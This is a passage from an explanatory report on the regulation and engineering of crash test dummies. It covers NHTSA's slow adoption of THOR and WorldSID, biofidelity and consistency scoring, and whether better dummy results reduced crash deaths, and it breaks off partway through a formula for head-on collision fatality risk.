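The same dummy had a fault in its spine box, the steel backbone inside its chest. Repeated crashes loosened six screws, which rattled in their holes and added noise to the acceleration signals. Laboratories had to take the dummy apart and tighten the screws by hand. In 2011, SAE published a remedy that added side plates with recessed bolts. NHTSA found that this removed the noise without otherwise changing the dummy's response.

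The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in 2014 to adopt both improvements. NHTSA proposed them in December 2019 and issued the final rule on 3 January 2025, almost 11 years after the petition. Carmakers and the main dummy manufacturer wanted technicians to put the jacket on a standard form before measuring it, because they found that measurements of soft jackets were inconsistent without one. NHTSA made the form optional. It also relaxed several of its proposed tolerances, which it had found unnecessarily tight, and conceded that not every new jacket would fit every existing dummy.

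The court's demand for a fixed specification explains only part of this delay. The original drawing was wrong, and in 2006 NHTSA turned down a chance to correct it. But because the drawings are part of a federal regulation, even improving how six screws are held in place required a formal proposal, public comments and a final rule. The rule was due to take effect on 18 February 2025, but NHTSA moved the date to 20 March after a presidential freeze on new regulations. The revised specification is now in the Code of Federal Regulations.

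## How did Hybrid III, WorldSID and THOR become regulatory instruments?

NHTSA took almost 11 years to change the jacket and spine box of one dummy, and replacing a whole dummy takes much longer. The agency has been developing THOR, its intended successor to the Hybrid III average man, since about the time Hybrid III entered the rules in 1986. In early 2026, THOR was still not in Part 572. WorldSID, a side-impact dummy, is in United Nations rules but not in American ones. The table shows how far the average-male version of each dummy has come:

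| Dummy | Euro NCAP | UN regulations | US safety standards | US star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid III | Driver in the main frontal test until 2020 | Frontal crashes | Since 1986 | In use |
| WorldSID | Side tests since 2015 | Pole impacts | Not adopted | Planned |
| THOR | Driver in the main frontal test since 2020 | Planned for Regulation 137 | Proposed in 2023 | Planned |

### Hybrid III, a carmaker's dummy

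General Motors developed Hybrid III in the 1970s to measure how a frontal crash affects a person. It started from Hybrid II and mainly improved the neck and chest. The head is an aluminium shell under a vinyl skin. The neck is a column of rubber and aluminium discs with a steel cable through the middle. A single pin joint connects the neck to the head, so a load cell there measures the total load between them but cannot separate the pull of muscles from the load on bone.

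Hybrid III has six steel ribs, lined with an energy-absorbing material, that connect the spine to a breastbone. An arm inside the chest turns as the breastbone moves inward, providing the dummy's only measurement of chest deflection. GM tuned the ribs to match Kroell's cadaver tests, which loaded the chest with a disc. A belt loads the chest more slowly, which probably explains why the dummy's chest may be too stiff under a belt.

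GM petitioned NHTSA to adopt Hybrid III, and NHTSA did so in July 1986. This was an obvious conflict of interest, because GM had designed the instrument for enforcing a standard it had to meet. But the new dummy did not make the test easier in every respect. It came with a legal limit on chest deflection, then 3 inches (76 mm), which Hybrid II did not have. The regulation also made the drawings public, so other companies could build the dummy and check GM's work. Carmakers could keep using Hybrid II until 1997.

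### WorldSID and the rival side-impact dummies

In a side crash, the door strikes the occupant's shoulder, ribs and hip. Hybrid III is a poor instrument for this because its gauge measures how far the chest compresses from front to back. By the 1990s, American and European regulators had each adopted a different side-impact dummy. A carmaker selling in both markets had to pass tests with both, and padding that lowered one dummy's readings would not necessarily lower the other's.

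In 1997, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began developing a common replacement. Governments and carmakers from Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region shared the work. They had a production design by 2004, and ISO published the specification as standard 15830.

The average-male WorldSID has one shoulder rib, three chest ribs and two abdominal ribs on the side facing the impact. The ribs are made of a nickel-titanium alloy that can bend a long way and spring back. Sensors measure how far each rib moves toward the middle of the body, so engineers can see, for example, whether an armrest is pushing into the abdomen while the chest is well protected. Load cells measure the forces on the shoulder and pelvis.

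In 2013 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a global rule on pole impacts that uses WorldSID as its dummy. UN Regulation 135 then added a similar test to the type-approval system. In these tests, a car slides sideways into a narrow rigid pole at up to 32 km/h, much as a skidding car hits a tree. Euro NCAP began using WorldSID in its side tests in 2015.

The United States had acted earlier and so used older dummies. When NHTSA added a pole test to FMVSS 214, its side-impact standard, in 2007, it chose the ES-2re, an improved version of a European dummy, to represent an average man and the SID-IIs to represent a small woman. Because American regulators already had a pole test, they had less to gain from WorldSID than countries without one.

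*New Car Assessment Program* (2015) sets out NHTSA's plan to overhaul the American star ratings and use WorldSID from the 2019 model year. Most commenters had supported using WorldSID, but some worried about the cost of the dummies and the time needed to obtain them. Others asked NHTSA to use the same injury criteria as Euro NCAP. This was sensible because a shared dummy saves carmakers little if two programmes draw different conclusions from the same reading.

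### What THOR measures

NHTSA led the development of THOR (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint) and published the first version, THOR Alpha, in 2001. It released a revised dummy, THOR-NT, in 2005 and further modifications in 2011. The European Union's THORAX project contributed an improved shoulder, based on work at Chalmers University in Sweden. NHTSA then converted the drawings to metric units and published new sets in 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2023. The dummy's size and shape come from a 1980s University of Michigan study that defined the average male car occupant as 175.1 cm tall and 76.57 kg.

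THOR's head has three accelerometers and three sensors for rotational speed, so it can supply the data for BrIC, the rotational brain injury criterion. Its face has a layer of foam underneath and no nose, mouth or eye sockets. NHTSA chose this blank surface because it makes contact with an air bag or steering wheel more consistent from test to test.

THOR's head is connected to its neck by a pin joint in the middle and a cable at the front and back. The joint carries the load that would pass through bone and ligament, and the cables stand in for muscles. Most neck injuries of AIS 2 or worse in car crashes are fractures, so it helps to know the load on the bones alone. The design also reproduces a delay that researchers saw in belted volunteers. When the body stopped, the head at first moved forward without turning much, while the neck was already tilting. THOR's head, like a person's, can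 nod a little before the joint registers significant bending.

THOR's chest can measure compression away from the breastbone, which Hybrid III's single gauge can miss. THOR's ribs slope downward like a person's, and sensors track four points on the rib cage, two high and two low. Each sensor is a rod that shortens as the ribs move inward, mounted on pivots that record its angle in two directions. The rod's length and two angles give the point's position in three dimensions.

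Two similar sensors measure the abdomen, and load cells in the hip sockets measure the force travelling up the thigh. The spine bends at two flexible joints. The lower leg has a compressible shin and a cable that acts as an Achilles tendon.

These features should help engineers compare modern belts and air bags. In sled tests that Sunnevång and colleagues published in 2014, THOR distinguished between different restraints and crash severities better than Hybrid III, according to NHTSA. The agency also describes three identical crash tests in which the passenger dummy's head readings varied far more than the driver's. Investigators found that the passenger air bag had torn in two of them, and the readings were highest when the tears were largest. The carmaker modified the vehicle, and the air bag did not tear in a later test. NHTSA attributes this discovery to the use of THOR, but a Hybrid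 III in the same seat might also have revealed the fault, since its head readings would probably have risen too.

### Why rating programmes can move first

A rating programme has to distinguish among cars that already pass the safety standard, which is harder when most cars do well. After NHTSA toughened its star ratings for the 2011 model year, many new cars quickly earned four or five stars. In its 2015 plan, NHTSA called Hybrid III "still sufficient" for the safety standard FMVSS 208 but wanted a more sensitive dummy for ratings.

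Euro NCAP is also free of the constraints that the Chrysler ruling placed on NHTSA, because its scores have no legal force. It announced in March 2015 that it would use THOR and began doing so in 2020 through a technical bulletin. The bulletin adopts NHTSA's drawings with some changes, including Hybrid III lower legs and a different spine adjustment that makes room for a data recorder inside the dummy.

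Euro NCAP did not issue engineering drawings for its changes. NHTSA accepts that this may be good enough for ratings, but warns that dummies built without drawings could eventually differ too much for use under American law. The warning is credible, since copies of the small female dummy gave different readings depending on which of two jackets they were fitted with. But Euro NCAP has been rating cars with the better chest since 2020, while NHTSA has been refining its specification.

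A ratings programme run by a regulator can be held up by the regulatory process even when the legal standard does not bind it. NHTSA planned to rate 2019 models with THOR and WorldSID but did not do so. When it asked for views in 2013, some commenters wanted new dummies to go through a formal regulatory process before being used in ratings. NHTSA still links its ratings closely to regulation, since all the dummies in the programme are in Part 572.

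### Dummies that break

NHTSA's *Advanced Anthropomorphic Test Devices Development and Implementation Plan* (2024) divides the introduction of a dummy into nine stages, beginning with the first concept. Poor durability is one reason dummies go back for redesign. A dummy must move like a human body in a crash that would break human bones, and still be usable in another test. Softer, more human-like ribs are easier to damage. NHTSA describes biofidelity and durability as "often competing priorities", especially in the chests of small female dummies.

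The 2018 version of THOR-05F, the small female THOR, went through six full-vehicle crash tests in the front seats without serious problems. When engineers then tested it in the rear seat on a sled that reproduced a 35 mph crash, its ribs deformed, sensors broke and the laboratory lost data. NHTSA changed the materials, the shape of the chest and the position of the sensors, and the new version was undamaged in the same test.

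The small female WorldSID has had more problems. Its chest was not human-like enough, and its pelvic bones shifted inside the artificial flesh. The parts for a first redesign were not durable, so engineers tried another rib material. Computer simulations suggested that this second redesign would work, but NHTSA reported in 2026 that it was still waiting to test the physical parts.

The average-male THOR is further along. It withstood a series of unbelted crash tests, including some at 30 mph, 5 mph above the legal maximum for that test. Its problems have been smaller. The face foam wears out and needs regular replacement. In 2015, rear-seat tests damaged the abdomen sensors, and NHTSA redesigned the bag around them. Carmakers complained that they often had to repair or replace the chest sensors. The voltage from these sensors also sometimes dropped suddenly, though NHTSA found that processing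 the signal removed the drops.

### Patents and a dominant supplier

Congress did not forbid NHTSA to base a standard on patented devices, but when it passed the 1966 Act, it assumed that the agency would not require a device covered by a single patent without first getting the owner to supply it or license it on reasonable terms. NHTSA also has practical reasons for caution, because the owner of a proprietary part could raise its price, stop making it, or alter it in a way that changes the dummy's readings.

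Humanetics, formed in 2010 when the two jacket makers merged, holds two patents on THOR's improved shoulder, so NHTSA designed a different shoulder. The patented one uses a spring and an adjustable friction joint, while NHTSA's uses a rubber cylinder that twists. The 2023 proposal allows either.

The chest sensors proved harder. The sensor in NHTSA's drawings, the IR-TRACC, measures its own length by the amount of infrared light that passes along a telescoping tube. NHTSA knew of no patent on it, but only Humanetics made it. In 2016 the agency asked for alternatives that would fit in the same space and found one, the S-Track, which uses a scissor mechanism. After several rounds of tests, NHTSA concluded that the two sensors were equivalent, except possibly for the abdomen in sled tests. In 2022 Humanetics bought the company that makes the S-Track.

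NHTSA still thought allowing both sensors would be enough to keep them available. A second design protects laboratories if the first develops a fault, but it does little to keep prices down when one company owns both suppliers. Two other companies sell similar sensors, and Euro NCAP already accepts one of them, but NHTSA learned of them too late to include them in the proposal.

The alternatives also create a new uncertainty for carmakers, because NHTSA could test a car with any permitted version of the dummy and the car would have to pass with all of them. A carmaker that tested with one shoulder design and one type of sensor would have to trust that the others gave the same result.

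### The cost of a new dummy

A THOR costs about $550,000 to $750,000, depending on its instruments and whether it has an internal data recorder. Special equipment for its qualification tests adds roughly $50,000. NHTSA estimates that assembling the dummy takes 80 hours and that a full set of qualification tests takes another 80. THOR costs more to maintain than Hybrid III and about the same as WorldSID.

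Laboratories can spread these costs over many crashes, but redesigning cars may cost more. A 2018 report for the European Commission put the initial cost of meeting a proposed THOR-based test at €16 per vehicle, or €3.2 million for a model that sells 200,000 cars. This estimate was for cars that met the existing test only with Hybrid III. The report projected that the new test would make cars 6 percent more effective at preventing serious injuries. The proposal also included stricter injury limits, so that gain can't be attributed to the dummy alone.

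In the United States, NHTSA plans to let carmakers choose whether the agency tests their cars with THOR or Hybrid III. It expects many to choose THOR because they already use it for Euro NCAP and could then run fewer tests. Having the choice would reduce opposition to the rule, but a carmaker whose car does worse with THOR could keep Hybrid III. The option will improve protection only where carmakers already want to design for THOR, unless NHTSA later withdraws Hybrid III as it withdrew Hybrid II.

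### Freezing a design that is still changing

Even a small change to a dummy can undermine the evidence behind it. Humanetics suggested shortening THOR's rib guide, which stops the ribs from moving too far down, because some dummies were having difficulty passing one of Euro NCAP's chest tests. NHTSA pointed out that it might have to check whether the new part altered the dummy's biofidelity or its responses in the tests behind the chest injury criterion. NHTSA didn't change the part, because its own dummies were passing its own version of the chest test.

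A regulator has to stop accepting improvements to a dummy at some point to finish a rule, but stopping too early puts a fault into law. Cars also keep changing, and NHTSA is already adapting THOR for reclined seats, which may become common in self-driving cars.

A finished dummy design still needs two regulations before it can be used in FMVSS 208 tests. The 2023 proposal would only add the average-male THOR to Part 572. NHTSA must then amend FMVSS 208 to allow tests with the dummy and set injury limits for it. The agency had planned to propose that amendment soon after the Part 572 proposal.

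### The plan for UN Regulation 137

Progress on THOR has also been slow at the UN, even though the process there does not have to satisfy an American court's definition of "objective" and can move faster, as it did with WorldSID. When Regulation 137 took effect in 2015, one of its aims was to encourage restraints that work well across a wider range of crashes. Two years later, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) concluded in a study for the European Commission that the new test differed too little from the existing Regulation 94 to achieve this. TRL recommended replacing the average-male Hybrid III in Regulation 137 with THOR, mainly because THOR predicts chest injuries better.

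The Commission made this a priority in 2019 and aimed for a vote at the end of 2021. Japan joined the effort in 2020. TRL then asked dummy makers and laboratories whether THOR was ready, and many wanted changes to the dummy or its qualification tests first. Most also wanted a UN group to coordinate the work. By May 2023, according to NHTSA, the UN forum had not set up such a group, and the amendment had no date.

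The two systems have different bottlenecks. In the United States, one agency owns the drawings and can settle a technical dispute, but it must then take every detail through federal rulemaking. UN members can vote a dummy into a regulation once they agree, but nobody in Europe has formal control of THOR's design, so an ISO group that wanted changes had to ask Humanetics to investigate them. Cautious governments also have a reason to wait, because the UN would be adopting a dummy whose designers had not yet put it into American law.

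### The American timetable in 2026

In 2021, a House committee noted that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years and said it was "anxiously awaiting" the average-male THOR. It told the agency to propose an overdue update of the star ratings that would use the most advanced dummies. NHTSA replied on the dummies in its 2026 report to Congress, saying only that it is considering the comments on its 2023 proposal.

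In late 2024, NHTSA published a ten-year plan for its ratings. The chart for the first five years, NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, includes the average-male THOR in frontal crashes and the average-male WorldSID in side crashes. The small female versions come later. Within a year, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the first group of changes, which concerned pedestrian protection and driver assistance, after carmakers asked for more time.

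On 20 November 2025, the U.S. government released the design of THOR-05F. The dummy has more than 150 sensors and can collect three times as many injury measurements as current dummies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement (2025). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticized "years of delays" and linked the dummy to the administration's position that there are only two sexes. The release allowed manufacturers to build the dummy and carmakers to start testing with it.

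It did not change the law. The department said it would consider THOR-05F for ratings and safety standards only after a final rule, and gave no date for that rule. Humanetics, which has an interest in early adoption, reports in *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* that NHTSA hopes to finish the rule by 2027 or 2028. That looks optimistic. In 2023 NHTSA expected to complete the supporting research that year, but in 2026 it was still working on the injury criteria and seating procedure and planning more crash tests.

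In its 2026 report, NHTSA said it was trying to meet or beat the deadlines for the small female dummies in its ratings plan. That August, it proposed a new plan covering 2026 to 2035. The proposal would delay the updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). NHTSA took comments until 16 October.

The She DRIVES Act, which some senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would set deadlines for NHTSA to adopt the advanced THOR and WorldSID dummies. A deadline could help with the average-male THOR, which has had a complete specification since 2023 and mainly needs a decision. It would be riskier for the small female WorldSID, because NHTSA could meet the deadline only by freezing whatever design it had at the time.

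## How is a dummy shown to be human-like and consistent?

Before NHTSA adds a dummy to Part 572, it checks whether the dummy responds to an impact as a human body would, whether its readings are consistent, and whether it withstands repeated severe tests. THOR-05F, which represents a small woman, is the most recent dummy to go through these checks. On 21 January 2026, NHTSA engineers and a contractor presented results for the redesigned version.

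### Scoring biofidelity

NHTSA measures biofidelity with its Biofidelity Ranking System, or BioRank. Engineers repeat an impact that researchers have already tried on cadavers or volunteers, then compare the dummy's curve of, say, force against time with the average human curve. Watkins, Hutter and colleagues, in *Initial Biofidelity Comparison Between THOR-05F and Hybrid-III 5th Percentile Female ATDs*, set out the calculation. They first shift the dummy's curve in time to line it up with the human one. The score is then

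Score = Σ |D(t) − H(t)| / Σ S(t)

D is the dummy's response at each instant, H is the average human response and S is the standard deviation among the human subjects.

Suppose the average cadaver force at three instants is 1,000, 2,000 and 1,500 newtons, with standard deviations of 200, 300 and 250. The dummy's forces are 1,200, 2,450 and 1,600. The gaps of 200, 450 and 100 add up to 750, and so do the standard deviations, so the score is 1.0. A perfect match would score 0, and a score of 1.0 means the dummy is, on average, one standard deviation from the typical cadaver.

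NHTSA wants a score below 2. If human responses follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of people fall within two standard deviations of the average, so a dummy that meets the target usually responds like someone in the population, though perhaps not like a typical person. The target is lenient, because a typical response corridor extends only one standard deviation either side of the average, and a dummy could stay outside it for the whole impact and still score 1.9. The target is also easier to meet where the human subjects varied more. Engineers align the curves before scoring them, so a dummy that responds too late is not penalized, although in a real crash a head that moves late may hit an air bag that has already begun to deflate.

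Engineers average the scores within each test, then across the tests for each body region, and finally across the regions. The January 2026 results were as follows:

| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Leg | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

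THOR-05F scored better than Hybrid III in every body region, with by far the largest lead in the chest. Part of THOR-05F's advantage is unsurprising, because NHTSA published response requirements for it during development, whereas Hybrid III's designers worked decades earlier and mostly from scaled male data. Even so, Hybrid III's chest score of more than 4 is a serious fault, because the law still prescribes this dummy for judging chest injury. The labels in NHTSA's *THOR 5th Percentile Female*, a two-page public summary, are less informative than the scores. They rate both Hybrid III's chest and its neck "poor", although the neck missed the target by only 0.08.

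Averaging can also hide a bad result. In their earlier comparison, Watkins and colleagues drove a rigid bar into the lower abdomen of a THOR-05F. The force scored 4.67, far outside the human range, while the depth of the dent scored 0.18, almost perfect. The test's average of 2.42 was then averaged with a better result from the upper abdomen, so the abdomen as a whole scored 1.55 and met the target.

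The final average gives the shoulder as much weight as the chest, although chest injuries are much more likely to kill. NHTSA chose not to use an international scoring system partly because its weights for tests and body regions were subjective, but using equal weights is also a subjective choice.

### The cadavers behind the chest score

For the chest tests, engineers strike the dummy with a 14 kg probe at 4.3 metres per second. The corridors for the upper chest come from work on six female cadavers, published only in November 2025. Against these corridors, THOR-05F scored 1.78 for force, 1.70 for deflection measured from outside and 1.89 for deflection measured by its own sensors. For the lower chest, NHTSA took corridors for an average man, based on seven cadavers, and scaled them down. Against these, the dummy scored 1.51 for force and 0.48 for deflection.

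The dummy therefore came closest to failing in the test for which NHTSA had data from women. This doesn't prove that scaled corridors overstate how human-like the dummy is, since the two tests strike different parts of the chest. But the weakest score, 1.89, is for internal deflection, the kind of measurement NHTSA uses to predict chest injury with the average-male THOR.

Six cadavers also give only a rough idea of how much women vary. If responses follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation at any instant could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. A dummy that scores 1.89 against the six could be anywhere from less than one to about three standard deviations from the average small woman. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with Hybrid III, because both dummies are scored against the same corridors and the gap between them is large. It matters much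 more for the claim that THOR-05F meets the target.

Outside the chest, Watkins and colleagues relied mostly on scaled data. The corridors for the head, face, abdomen and knee came from scaled cadaver results, and the neck corridors came from the Navy's sled runs with male volunteers. A good neck score therefore means that the dummy's neck moves like a scaled-down version of a fit man's.

### From 570 tests to a qualification band

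Since 1972, American courts have expected a regulatory dummy to give consistent readings. NHTSA checked THOR-05F's consistency with the dummy's qualification tests. There are 15 kinds of test, and engineers perform four of them on both the left and right sides, for a total of 19. NHTSA ran each test five times on each of three dummies in its own laboratory, and had three outside laboratories each run the same tests on one dummy. That made six series of 95 tests, or 570 in all.

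For each measurement, NHTSA calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It set a maximum of 10 percent across all dummies and laboratories, and every measurement met it. The coefficient was 2 to 3 percent for the head impact and highest, at 9.5 percent, for the face impact.

In the upper-chest test, the probe's peak force averaged 1,995 newtons over 30 tests, with a standard deviation of 89 newtons, or 4.5 percent of the mean (the coefficient of variation). NHTSA then set the qualification band at 10 percent either side of the mean, from 1,796 to 2,195 newtons. A laboratory preparing a THOR-05F for a crash test would strike its chest with the same probe and check that the peak force fell within the band.

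The band extends 2.2 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the results follow a bell curve, about one test in 40 on a sound dummy would fall outside it. Chest deflection is less consistent. Its coefficient of variation is 6.5 percent in the upper chest and 8.5 percent in the lower, so roughly one upper-chest test in eight and one lower-chest test in four would fail. Technicians could then adjust the dummy, replace a part or repeat the test, but this could take time, because a full qualification involves 24 tests and 66 requirements.

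Two dummies at opposite ends of the force band would differ by 22 percent, about as much as two Hybrid II heads could differ and still pass the 1970s drop test. NHTSA calculated the band from dummies rather than cadavers, so a dummy that passes is only about as human-like as the three dummies in the study.

The study's design has two limits. Only one dummy went to the outside laboratories, so NHTSA could not see whether different dummies react differently to a laboratory's way of working. NHTSA had also built the three original prototypes with a single manufacturer, Humanetics, so the study could not compare dummies from different manufacturers. Other companies can make the dummy now that the drawings are public, and the trouble with the small female Hybrid III's jackets arose from differences between two manufacturers' products.

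### Why durability competes with biofidelity

A softer, more human-like rib cage must compress further to absorb the same energy, which brings the ribs closer to permanent bending and the sensors closer to the end of their travel. A small female dummy has a shallower chest, which leaves less room for this compression.

The ribs of the 2018 THOR-05F deformed in a harsh rear-seat sled test. The deceleration peaked at 40 g, and the seat belt had neither a pretensioner, which removes slack, nor a load limiter, which lets the belt give slightly to reduce the force on the chest. NHTSA repeated the test on the redesigned dummy. Engineers recorded the positions of 60 points on its ribs before and after, and the distances between them all changed by less than 3 mm.

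NHTSA also ran the chest tests at 10, 20 and 30 percent more energy than normal by raising the probe's speed from 4.30 to up to 4.90 metres per second. It then retested the dummy at the normal speed, and the dummy still met its qualification requirements. An inspection found no damage.

The stronger chest lost little biofidelity. NHTSA gives a chest score of 1.4 for the 2018 version and 1.5 for the current one. That difference is too small to mean much, since the score depends heavily on which tests are included. Watkins and colleagues gave an earlier THOR-05F a score of 1.89, counting only the upper-chest impact.

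### The average-male THOR

NHTSA's 2023 proposal to adopt the average-male THOR contains a more complete assessment, including whole-body sled tests. It also splits biofidelity in two. External biofidelity concerns how the dummy loads the car around it, such as the force it puts on a belt. Internal biofidelity concerns the responses inside the dummy that engineers use to predict injury. The table gives both scores, rounded to two decimals:

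| Body region | THOR, internal | Hybrid III, internal | THOR, external | Hybrid III, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 6.64 |
| Neck | 2.16 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 4.32 |
| Chest | 0.92 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 2.07 |
| Abdomen | 1.47 | 1.63 | 2.80 | 3.47 |
| Knee, thigh and hip | 1.40 | 3.88 | 1.73 | 6.67 |
| Lower leg | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Whole body | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.99 | 1.78 |
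| Overall | 1.27 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 3.72 |

THOR scores clearly better overall, but not in the tests that most resemble a crash. When the whole dummy is belted into a sled, the two designs score about the same, and THOR's external score is slightly worse and only just within the target. NHTSA cites a 2018 study by other researchers that also found similar scores for the two dummies in a sled representing a production car. Good scores for separate body parts evidently do not guarantee an equally large improvement in the whole dummy. THOR may still be better at detecting injuries, because it measures the chest at four points instead of one.

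THOR's knee joint is less human-like than Hybrid III's, with an external score of 2.28 against 1.07. NHTSA advises users to consider this when assessing knee ligament injuries.

The THOR consistency study covered three dummies and three laboratories. NHTSA investigated any coefficient of variation of 5 percent or more, and above 10 percent it reviewed the whole procedure and inspected the dummy. Several problems came from the tests themselves. At NHTSA's own laboratory, technicians had been seating the dummy slightly twisted, so the right side of its abdomen always compressed more than the left. The original upper-leg test was so gentle that noise obscured the signal from the hip. NHTSA replaced the 5 kg impactor with a 12 kg one and raised the speed, which gave almost four times the energy. The variation then fell from more than 10 percent to 5 percent or less.

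Readings from one neck at an outside laboratory raised the variation in neck force to 12.2 percent. NHTSA could not tell whether the laboratory's pendulum or damage to the neck caused this. The foam in the face was another weak point because it hardened slightly with each impact, even after a day without use. A new piece lasted eight or nine impacts before the force fell outside the human range.

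NHTSA often points out that the variation drops below 5 percent once it leaves out tests that missed the qualification band. That is partly circular, since removing the most extreme results always reduces the variation. The argument has some merit because laboratories usually wouldn't knowingly use a dummy that had just failed, but sometimes they do. Saunders, Parent and Martin's *THOR-50M Fitness Assessment in FMVSS No. 208 Unbelted Crash Tests* describes a series of 19 crash tests in which one dummy's neck exceeded its limit of 3,210 newtons by about 200. The laboratory had no qualified spare, so it ran the last two crashes with that neck. Yet according to the 2023 proposal, the dummies in this series met the specifications "in all cases".

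Choosing a 10 percent band was also a judgement. NHTSA considered two standard deviations, but the head impact results were so consistent that this would have left a band of 1.8 percent and failed two of 26 tests on brand-new dummies. NHTSA wanted to allow for wear, differences between laboratories and variation in later batches of parts. Euro NCAP uses bands of 1 to 10 percent for the same dummy, with different midpoints, so a THOR that qualifies in Europe might not qualify in the United States.

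### Consistency in a crash

A qualification test delivers one controlled blow to one part of the dummy, but in a crash, small differences in posture or timing can change what the head hits. NHTSA's three series of sled tests with the average-male THOR included 174 sets of repeated measurements, and 29 of them varied by 10 percent or more. In one set, an unbelted passenger dummy went through the same 40 km/h crash three times and recorded HIC values of 309, 349 and 423.

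NHTSA calculates the variation in that set as 13.1 percent, but argues that it is harmless because all three scores are low. It divides the standard deviation of 47 by 1,724, the HIC that carries a 50 percent risk of serious injury, and gets less than 3 percent. This method is reasonable for dismissing large percentage variations in tiny forces, but it is too generous for a compliance test, where the limit is likely to be well below 1,724. The same standard deviation is about 7 percent of the present limit of 700.

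For the sled tests, NHTSA also used a formula for standard deviation that divides by the number of tests rather than by one less than that number. Its reason was that nobody had run any other sled series. But three runs are a small sample of what the dummy might do, and the usual formula raises the figure from 13 to 16 percent. NHTSA did not compare sled results between laboratories, so this work does not show how much two laboratories' results would differ for the same car.

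Some of this variation may come from belts, air bags and seating rather than the dummy. NHTSA traced one large difference in head rotation to slightly different contact with the sun visor and the roof. Carmakers have to leave a margin for such differences, whatever their source.

### What remained unfinished for THOR-05F

By January 2026, NHTSA had finished scoring THOR-05F's biofidelity by body region but was still running the full-body sled tests. The average-male THOR lost most of its advantage in such tests, so the average score of 1.21 may overstate how human-like the small female dummy is in a car.

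Early evidence from outside NHTSA's assessment is encouraging. *Biomechanical Responses of Small Female Human Surrogates during Frontal Sled Tests* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, compares THOR-05F, the small female Hybrid III and small female cadavers in the driver's seat of a Toyota Camry mounted on a sled. The 16 tests, at 30 and 56 km/h, used a modern belt and an air bag. THOR-05F moved more like the cadavers than Hybrid III did, and its chest deflection was probably closer to theirs.

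In the same tests, Hybrid III also overpredicted one injury and underpredicted another. At 30 km/h, its neck readings predicted serious injury, but no cadaver suffered a neck fracture. At 56 km/h, a cadaver broke four ribs, a serious injury that Hybrid III's chest deflection did not predict. THOR-05F's larger deflections might have predicted it. So few cadavers were tested that the rib fractures could reflect one woman's weak ribs, and the thesis calls for more cadaver tests.

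It is also too early to say what injury THOR-05F would have predicted, because NHTSA has not finished the dummy's injury criteria. The dummy can measure 35 mm of chest compression, and three copies will give roughly the same reading, but engineers cannot yet convert that reading into an accepted probability of broken ribs. They need matched-pair tests to do so, and the redesign of the chest has added to the work. According to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, researchers are now putting the current THOR-05F through a sled test already run on small female cadavers and Hybrid III.

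## Do good test results mean fewer deaths, and can makers design to the test?

Even when a dummy responds like a person, test results can be misleading if the test crash differs from the crashes that kill people, or if carmakers improve only what the test measures. Researchers look for these problems in records of real crashes. In the United States, the main record is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's census of fatal crashes since 1975. NHTSA also keeps a sample of all police-reported crashes, most of them nonfatal.

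### Lives saved by safer cars

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. NHTSA had already estimated how much each technology reduces the risk of death, starting by comparing cars of the same model built just before and just after the technology was added. Kahane combined these estimates and applied them to the deaths in FARS.

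If 1,000 unbelted drivers died in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags would have cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. The model runs this calculation in reverse. If FARS records 381 deaths of belted drivers in cars with all three technologies, the model's estimate is that the equipment saved 619 others.

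Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including the growing use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56 percent. Everything else together, including safer roads, better medicine and a smaller share of young drivers, cut it by 57 percent.

A later announcement, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. That overstates the standards' effect, because carmakers fitted some of the equipment before they had to. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 37 percent of the benefits, measured in dollars, to such voluntary changes.

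These totals are also weak evidence that testing with crash test dummies saves lives. Seat belts account for about half the lives saved in 2019, and their effect depends heavily on whether people wear them. Other technologies counted in the totals, such as electronic stability control and reflective tape on trailers, prevent crashes and can be tested without a dummy. A better check is whether people are more likely to survive a crash in cars with better dummy readings.

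### Head-on collisions as a natural experiment

NHTSA began publishing crash test results for buyers in 1979. Its test used belted dummies at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal test of the time. Fewer than a quarter of the first year's cars met the legal limits for the head, chest and thigh at that speed, but more than 60 percent of 1986 to 1991 models did. Carmakers had studied the test films and made changes such as reducing the slack that belts let out in a crash and keeping the steering wheel away from the driver's head. Between the first four years and the 1987 to 1991 period, the average HIC fell from 1,052 to 827 and average chest acceleration from 54.9 to 46.5 g.

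To find out whether this saved lives, Kahane had studied head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. Both cars are in the same crash, so careless driving beforehand does little to explain which driver survives. Weight and age still matter, and Kahane allowed for them with a formula for the probability that driver 1 dies:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

x = 0.616 − 5.427 ln(W₁ / W₂) + 0.0531(A₁ − A₂) + 0.34(F₁ − F₂)

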